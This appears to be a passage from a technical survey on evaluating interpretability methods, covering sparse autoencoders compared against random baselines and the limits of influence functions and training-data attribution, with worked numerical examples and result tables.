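Other baselines in the paper include partly trained checkpoints, shuffled labels and random rotations of a layer's activations. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because they mix the neurons' activations together. They would be useless for testing a standard linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

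### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

An SAE's dictionary entries are called latents. There are usually too many for people to label, so researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a description, and then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers rate a latent as more interpretable when these judgements are more accurate.

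Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on what the underlying model learned. They used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
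- the same, but with the trained matrices that convert words to vectors and back;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE and reported repeated runs only for the smallest model, so they could have missed a small gap between the trained and randomised versions of the largest.

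The untrained random networks did well and the control failed, even though the control had trained weights. Unlike the control, the random networks had a consistent vector for each word, and the score seems to depend heavily on that consistency. The score is also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the billion-parameter model, a much smaller SAE that rebuilt the activations far less accurately still got similar scores.

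Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring method, because many latents from random networks respond to a single word, and "activates on this word" is the easiest kind of description to write and check. The samples that Heap and colleagues print support this, since they include latents from randomised models that respond to "small", "tasks" or "trainers". The thread also quotes an earlier control in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They too found many single-word latents and could make little sense of the others.

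Heap and colleagues tried to quantify the difference with entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread across different words. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it generally stayed lower. But entropy alone is no better as a test, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions, which is the best sign in the study of something that training added.

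The SAEs may also have found real structure in the random networks' outputs. Suppose a word vector x is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE that recovers z from the output has found structure that came from the text. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

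Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest the result differs from the one for text because rare words tend to have distinct meanings, while a useful chess concept such as a fork is not necessarily rare. A random baseline therefore has to use the same kind of data as the claim it is meant to check.

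### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents are active on an input, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent contributes. They built three baselines. The first fixes the decoder at random directions, and the second fixes the encoder at random weights. In both, the rest of the SAE is trained as usual. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

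The table gives their results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with the best latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with the best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
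| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. Probing trains a classifier on only the latents that best separate, for example, positive from negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.50. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs holds only for the best baseline, and only on some measures. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Because each condition had only three training runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baseline and the trained SAE were equal.

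The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A latent could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a given concept's direction, although the researchers calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match that direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allowed a learned component of length 0.31 or so, and causal editing fell only slightly, to 0.68.

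Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the stricter comparison for these measures. It did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, but it kept roughly 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in the single-latent probing test. With tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

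Causal editing needs its own baseline. The test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In one failed run on Llama-3-8B, the SAE explained none of the variance and scored 0.49, as expected, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.53. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a close match there is little evidence of what the SAEs learned.

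Tests on artificial data, where the correct directions are known, give better evidence that reconstruction can mislead. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

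The paper appears to have no published reply as of early December 2026. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the design with the baselines on each measure separately.

Two later papers add to the doubts about how SAEs are evaluated. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and finds that two of its measures should not be used. The audit also finds that the other measures vary more between reruns, and separate good SAEs from bad ones less well, than researchers had assumed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a latent stays active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Allowing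 128 active latents instead of 32 improved reconstruction but lowered a rare latent's chance of staying active from 0.65 to 0.50.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

Even when an explanation beats a random network, other explanations may also fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and considers it the deeper problem. For probes, attributions and SAEs, the main source is underspecification, where many different explanations predict the same observations. Methods that switch off parts of a network suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several parts can each produce the behaviour alone.

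The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers look for a circuit, a set of units that accounts for the behaviour, by switching off all the units outside each candidate. The table shows the output of the full network and of each candidate circuit. Forcing a unit that is switched off has no effect.

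| Units kept | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, unit A alone, unit B alone, and both units together all reproduce the network perfectly. The two single-unit circuits are equally small, and nothing in the network favours either. A random baseline cannot help choose between them, because both describe the same network equally well. Someone who had tested only ordinary inputs should report that either unit is enough. Forcing the units one at a time identifies the right circuit, since only the circuit with both units then agrees with the full network. In a large language model, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions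 would distinguish them.

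## What influence scores are supposed to predict

An influence score is supposed to predict how a model would change if it were retrained without a given training example, which anyone with enough computing power can measure by leave-one-out retraining. Saliency maps have no agreed right answer, so researchers have to build test cases with a known one. For neural networks, influence scores often don't match the retraining results, and researchers disagree about whether the problem is the scores or the use of leave-one-out retraining as the target.

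### From removing an example to the formula

Let J(θ) be the total training loss for weights θ. Reducing the weight of one example z from 1 to 1 − ε changes the loss to J(θ) − εL(z, θ), and θ(ε) is the minimum of this new loss. Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and ε = 1 gives the model trained without z. Four steps lead to the influence function:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
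2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J.
3. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z), the rate at which the weights move as z starts to lose weight.
4. If that rate holds all the way to ε = 1, removing z moves the weights by H⁻¹∇L(z) and changes the query's loss by about ∇L(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), which is the influence score.

The derivation requires a unique minimum because otherwise θ(ε) would not be a single point. Step 1 assumes that training has converged, step 3 that H is invertible, and step 4 that the weights change linearly with ε.

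Neural networks usually violate the first three assumptions, and the fourth holds only approximately. Most of a network's curvature values lie near zero, where inverting H is unstable, and some are negative. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a ResNet whose most negative curvature value was about −5, while the regularisation was only about 0.0001. Practitioners therefore add a constant λ to the diagonal of H, a step called damping. H also has as many rows as the network has weights, so they use an iterative approximation instead of inverting it directly.

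A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the unique minimum matters. Suppose one training example has the loss ½(a + b − 2)² and the other has ½a². The best fit is a = 0, b = 2. Without the second example, every point on the line a + b = 2 is a minimum. Retraining from (0, 2), a warm start, stays there, while retraining from (0, 0), a cold start, ends at (1, 1). Removing the example changes a by 0 or 1, depending on where retraining starts. The influence formula gives 0, because the second example's gradient at (0, 2) is zero.

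The formula does not require the loss to have a unique minimum. Schioppa and colleagues prove that if the gradient is zero at some point and H is invertible there, the reweighted loss has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives the direction towards it. Retraining may still end up at a different point.

### How accuracy varies with the network

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured the mismatch on networks of increasing size. For each network, they chose the queries with the highest and the median loss. They took the 40 training examples with the highest scores for each query, removed them one at a time, and retrained each time from a warm start for 6% of the original steps. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

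| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median-loss query | MNIST, highest-loss query, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
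| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation for the highest-loss query falls as the networks get deeper. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent. It helped every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, three of the five networks did better without it. Each figure also comes from a single query, and on a small convolutional network like the one in the first row, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. The correlation also dropped markedly when Basu and colleagues replaced the top-scoring training examples with ones of low influence.

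Errors in approximating the inverse Hessian can't be the whole problem. In a tiny network trained on flower measurements, whose Hessian is small enough to invert exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without. Widening such a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

On ImageNet, the correlations for two randomly chosen queries were below 0.15, but the measured changes in loss were suspect. Training for two more epochs on all the data lowered the loss on one of the queries by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

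### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence scores and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from the current weights can reach a different minimum from retraining from scratch.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights.
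- The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops early, so continuing it changes the model even if all the data stay in place.
- The linearization error comes from extrapolating in a straight line.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts, and measured each by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. In image classifiers, an autoencoder, a small language model and several other networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks, the other two parts, linearization error and solver error, were at least ten times smaller. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with network depth.

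This suggests that the scores are a good approximation to something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In words, it gives the weights that result from raising the loss on one example while keeping the model's predictions on the training set, and the weights themselves, close to what they are now. In symbols, it is

argmin_θ (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/N) L(f(θ, x), t) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

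Here f(θ, x) is the network's output, θₛ is the set of weights at which training stopped, N is the number of training examples, and x and t are the input and label of the example to remove. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output y is from the current output yₛ:

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = L(y, tᵢ) − L(yₛ, tᵢ) − ∇L(yₛ, tᵢ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

For the loss ½(y − t)², this simplifies to ½(y − yₛ)², where the model's own predictions replace the training labels.

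In the three-number example from earlier, suppose that training on 1, 2 and 9 stops at θ = 3, before it reaches the best fit of 4. Continuing without the 9 takes θ to 1.5, a change of −1.5. But continuing with the 9 would have raised θ by 1, so the −1.5 combines the effect of removing the 9 with the effect of finishing training. The PBRF with λ = 0 minimises 3 · ½(θ − 3)² − ½(θ − 9)², which gives θ = 0, a change of −3 that is due entirely to the 9. The influence formula gives −6/3 = −2, again a third too small.

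Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST and measured the rank correlation between the influence scores and each of the three targets.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
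| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, chance alone can produce correlations of 0.4 in either direction, so the cold-start figures are consistent with no relationship. The warm-start figures are mostly lower than those Basu and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because their study used the top-scoring examples and this one used random ones.

Influence scores agree with the PBRF partly because of how the PBRF was defined. Bae and colleagues arrived at it by adding the conditions under which people compute influence scores to the retraining procedure, one by one. The high correlations show that the remaining approximations introduce little error, but not that the PBRF is what a user needs to know. It may be enough for a developer looking for wrong labels, since a mislabelled example should stand out when the model is trained to forget it. A developer deciding whether to delete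 some data and retrain needs to know the result of retraining, and the first column of the table gives no reason to trust the scores for that.

The PBRF also depends on the damping strength λ, which the user chooses. Koh and Liang reported that one iterative approximation was more accurate than another. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each, so the two calculations had different targets. Redefining the target as the PBRF therefore makes influence functions usable for describing the current model for a given λ, but not for predicting the results of retraining.

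### Influence fades during training

Even with a warm start and no randomness, a prediction may hold for only a short time. Suppose two training runs differ slightly along a direction with curvature h. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. If η = 0.01 and h = 5, the difference shrinks by 5% per step and is below 1% of its original size after 100 steps. If h = −5, it grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times its original size after 100 steps.

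Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on this growth. If reweighting an example by ε changes the gradient by at most Cε, the weights of the two runs differ by at most

Cε · S · (1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far and A limits how steeply the loss and its gradient can change. Upper bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic, but the measured differences did grow exponentially with S, both in BERT and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The straight-line extrapolation in the influence formula cannot keep up with exponential growth.

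They then tested how long the scores stayed useful. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they lowered the weight of one training example and continued training with the order of the data fixed. At each later step, they correlated the change in the test losses with the scores from the checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

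TracIn, a popular alternative, adds up the products of the example's and the query's gradients over several checkpoints, without using the Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues show that this sum does not fully account for the course of training, because it omits a term for how changing one step changes the gradients at every later step.

They conclude that influence scores are useful for short interventions. To correct a wrong prediction, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer for the query, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples whose label matched the wrong prediction. With the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% and saved 6% of the steps. The original labels were mostly correct, so the relabelling usually made them wrong. The experiment therefore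 shows that relabelling the chosen examples is an effective way to change the prediction, not that the examples were faulty.

### Retraining is noisy

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights have different losses on the same query. Removing a training example can therefore appear to lower the loss in one pair of runs and raise it in another.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on two datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks with each training image and ten without it, saved the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested for each pair whether the effect of removing the training image differed from zero.

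For a two-layer convolutional network on the digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied and 0.331 when the starting weights varied. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Larger models were noisier. With only the data order varying, the average on the digits rose to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. These values are best read as a ranking of the settings, because some are above 0.5, the average a well-calibrated test would give if removal had no effect on any pair.

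The average influence scores correlated with the effect of one additional training step on the example, but not with the average effects of removing it. This supports the view that the scores describe a small change to the current model. Nguyen and colleagues warn against scores that are more stable than the actual effects of removal. One method, the cosine similarity of the two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, while actual removal had 0.331 in the same setting. Few pairs of images had a consistent relationship across runs, and the researchers recommend trusting attributions only for those pairs.

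In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) respond by changing what a method should predict. Training draws one model from a distribution of possible models, and a good method should predict how removing an example shifts that distribution. They attribute the failed comparisons to noise in leave-one-out rather than a flaw in the measure itself.

Measuring the effect of removing a single example can take many training runs. Suppose the removal changes a query's average loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we average n runs with the example and n runs without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/n). For the effect to be twice the standard error, n must be 800, so measuring it takes 1,600 training runs.

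Removing a training example can also change the distribution of predictions across runs without moving the average much. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A method that ranks examples by their average effect would miss the importance of the second point.

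They also give influence functions a new justification that does not require a single minimum. Unrolled differentiation, the alternative to the formula, differentiates through the training run step by step. They prove that under certain conditions its result converges to the influence function, apart from movement along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The proof is compatible with the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues observed, because it assumes that the learning rate decays, the weights settle at a local minimum and the derivative stays bounded. Near such a minimum no direction has negative curvature, so small differences stop growing.

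### Influence as a hypothesis test

The average effect of removing a training example may not be enough to decide which example to remove. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) compares two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

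They define influence by how easily an observer could tell from the results whether the example was in the training data. If the best test has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 16% of each kind of error, μ is about 2. For training that consists of many similar steps, they prove that this one number is enough to describe the test in the limit.

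Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so their algorithm estimates it from one main training run and an auxiliary model. At each of many checkpoints, it compares the query's gradient with the gradient of a batch that includes the example and with the gradient of a batch that does not. It then finds the threshold that best separates the two sets of values.

Panda and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of their ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Relative to their average, the scores varied 64% less across three training runs.

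These results are good evidence that the method finds planted data, but weaker evidence that it measures the effect of removing an example. The model trains on the example throughout, so the "without" values come only from leaving it out of the batch used in the comparison. Choosing the threshold that gives the largest μ also inflates the scores of examples that make no difference.

### Predicting the effect of groups

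Most recent evaluations remove many examples at once. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), testers retrain models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by summing influence scores, and take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Suppose four training examples have the scores A = 3, B = 1, C = −1 and D = −2, where a positive score predicts that removing the example will raise the query's loss. A tester removes two at a time and retrains.

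| Removed | Predicted change in loss | Measured change in loss | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +4 | +2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | +1 | +0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 0 | +1.1 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | −3 | −1.5 | 4 | 4 |

Two subsets swap places, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The predictions for A and B and for C and D are twice as large as they should be, but this doesn't affect the score because it depends only on the order. Testers usually repeat the calculation for many queries and report the average.

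The effects of removing groups are easier to predict because they are larger relative to the noise from retraining. In the example with 1,600 training runs, removing 100 examples whose effects point in random directions would typically change the loss by 0.1, ten times as much as removing one. Eight runs with the group and eight without it would then be enough, instead of 800 of each. Grouping does not make the scores more accurate. If effects add up and retraining has no noise, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects over all subsets of a given size equals the correlation between the individual scores and the true individual effects.

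The effect of removing a very large group is harder still to predict, because the straight-line extrapolation has to cover a larger change. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, reached nearly perfect scores by removing the noise and most of the approximations. They fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same model. They compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every example's weight by working backwards through the whole training run. At each step, they record how the examples in that batch affected the final loss, then pass the remaining derivative back to the previous step.

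With random removals of 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods in the study. On the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97. The existing methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. These were TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. MAGIC's score fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%.

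These results qualify the claim that influence inevitably fades. A straight-line prediction can hold over an entire training run if the derivative accounts for every step, the removed group is small and the training procedure is smooth. In a smooth procedure, small changes in the examples' weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to adapt them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but then the scores leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

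The method suits a few queries better than many, because each one takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, but their running time hardly rises with more queries. The method also fixes the seed, so it predicts only what this particular run would have produced with different data. To predict the average result of retraining with new seeds, a user would have to average the scores over several runs.

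### Reweighting and rewriting

A high LDS shows that a method can predict the effects of random removals, but developers want to remove or emphasise the examples at the top of the ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC influence scores to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased a model's tendency to decline to answer unanswerable questions. One of the top examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply declining to give it.

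They deleted the selected examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubled their weight. Neither change had a consistent effect, and sometimes the models moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights did not help. But when they kept the instructions in those examples and replaced the responses, the models changed in the intended direction. Responses that declined to answer made the models decline more often, and responses that answered made them decline less. The effects were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples.

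They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the largest model. The table compares changing the examples that the influence scores ranked as most helpful to refusal with making the same changes to random examples. It shows safety scores on two benchmarks, where higher is safer.

| Change to the examples | Jailbreak prompts, top-ranked | Jailbreak prompts, random | HarmBench, top-ranked | HarmBench, random |
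|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Much of the effect comes from the rewriting itself. On the jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage as rewriting the top-ranked ones. The choice of examples mattered more on HarmBench and when the rewriting encouraged refusal. The improvement from encouraging refusal came with a drop from 0.516 to 0.252 on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

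Luo and colleagues note that rewriting responses does not test the influence formula, which predicts the effect of changing an example's weight while keeping its content the same. A rewritten response has a different gradient. When they recalculated the scores after rewriting responses to decline, examples that had discouraged declining now encouraged it. The scores seem to identify instructions where a different response would teach the model a lot. Many of the selected examples involved unanswerable questions, but choosing examples whose internal activations most strongly signalled unanswerability was less effective at making models decline. Many of the examples chosen this way already had responses that declined, which left little to change.

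Reweighting may have had little effect because of the approximation used. EK-FAC was among the methods that did no better than guessing when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of Gemma-2B's fine-tuning data, while the exact derivative predicted the results almost perfectly. Deleting the examples that an exact method ranks highest might therefore have worked. However, the top 2.5% of a ranking is a more extreme group than a random 1%, so the linear prediction could fail for it.

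## Randomisation and label-error tests for influence scores

Retraining is the most direct check on an influence score, but a reliable answer can take hundreds of training runs, so researchers also use tests that need less computation. They apply the parameter randomisation test, borrowed from work on saliency maps, to rankings of training examples. They also check whether the top-ranked example resembles the query, or plant wrong labels in the training data and count how many they can find using the scores.

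### Three tests for rankings

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of scoring training examples for a query. The explanations they studied support a prediction such as "cat" by showing a similar training image that is also a cat. Nine scores compare the inputs or hidden activations of the query and the training example. The other five compare g and g′, the gradients of the two examples' losses with respect to the weights. The simplest is the dot product g·g′. The influence function inserts the inverse Hessian, giving gᵀH⁻¹g′. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions affect the score.

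Each score faced three tests:

- In the parameter randomisation test, the researchers ranked the training examples for each query with a trained model and again with a random one. The rank correlation between the two should be close to zero.
- In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example should have the class that the model predicted for the query.
- In the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two, so that cats and trucks might share a label, and trained on the merged labels. If the query is a cat that the model classifies correctly, the top-ranked example should be another cat, not a truck.

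The experiments used six datasets of images, text and tabular data, with logistic regression and neural networks. The table shows average success rates for six of the scores. The relative influence function is the cosine version of the influence function.

| Score | Randomisation test | Same class on top | Same subclass on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
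| Influence function | Passed | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Cosine similarity between raw inputs fails the randomisation test automatically, because it never uses the model. Influence functions pass easily, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.06, but they return a same-class example only 37% of the time.

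As with saliency maps, random numbers would pass the randomisation test, so passing is weak evidence that a method works. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, influence functions had a correlation of −0.04, a same-class rate of 10% and a same-subclass rate of 6%. With ten classes, random scores would have done about as well on all three tests. The pass mark is also lenient, because the cosine of last-layer activations passed even though its correlation reached 0.60 on one dataset.

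### Why large gradients come out on top

A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a training example with a very long gradient can top the ranking for queries it barely resembles. Hanawa and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where few training images had very long gradients, but the influence function and the gradient dot product selected only from those few. The same images came up for many queries, regardless of class.

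Logistic regression makes the effect easy to calculate. This model has no hidden layers. It multiplies the input x by a weight matrix and turns the results into class probabilities. Hanawa and colleagues show that

g·g′ = (r·r′)(x·x′),

where the residual r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class. Suppose the query is a photograph of a cat to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.4 for fox. Its residual is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Two training photographs are equally similar to it as inputs. All three inputs have length 1, and x·x′ is 0.5 for both training photographs.

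| Training photograph | Predicted cat, dog, fox | Residual | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.038 | 0.47 |
| A dog mistaken for a fox | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | (0.10, −0.90, 0.80) | 0.090 | 0.11 |

The cat photograph ranks highest by cosine and the dog photograph by dot product. The dog is a valid answer if the question is about influence, because a small training step on it lowers the query's loss more than twice as much as the same step on the cat. The step on the dog does this by making the model predict "fox" less often.

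A top example from a different class is therefore a fault only in an explanation meant to show similar cases. Hanawa and colleagues limit their conclusions to such explanations and describe both class tests as tests of plausibility. They argue that people who are shown a dog as the reason for a prediction of "cat" will distrust the model even when it is right. The 37% figure shows that influence functions are poor at finding convincingly similar examples, but not that they are wrong about what would happen after retraining.

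The same few images come up for many queries, which is more worrying. An outlier may affect many predictions, but listing it for every query explains little about any one prediction.

Gradient length is only part of the cause. Replacing the dot product in the influence function with a cosine raised the same-class rate from 9% to 82% for a convolutional network on MNIST, and from 24% to 100% for a neural network on news headlines, but only from 10% to 12% on CIFAR-10. Even for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the influence function with cosine reached only 13%, while the plain cosine of gradients reached 100%. Those two scores differ only in the inverse Hessian, so the inverse Hessian, or the researchers' approximation of it, must have lowered the rate. One possible reason is that inverting the Hessian magnifies directions of low curvature, which may have little to do with the class.

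The cosine of gradients scores almost perfectly, but in two-class logistic regression it can do so with any weights. The residual is (−a, a) for one class and (b, −b) for the other, with a and b positive, so the cosine between residuals is 1 for examples with the same label and −1 for examples with different labels. If pixel values are never negative, a same-class image always ranks first, as long as at least one overlaps with the query. Passing the test in this case is therefore no evidence about the model.

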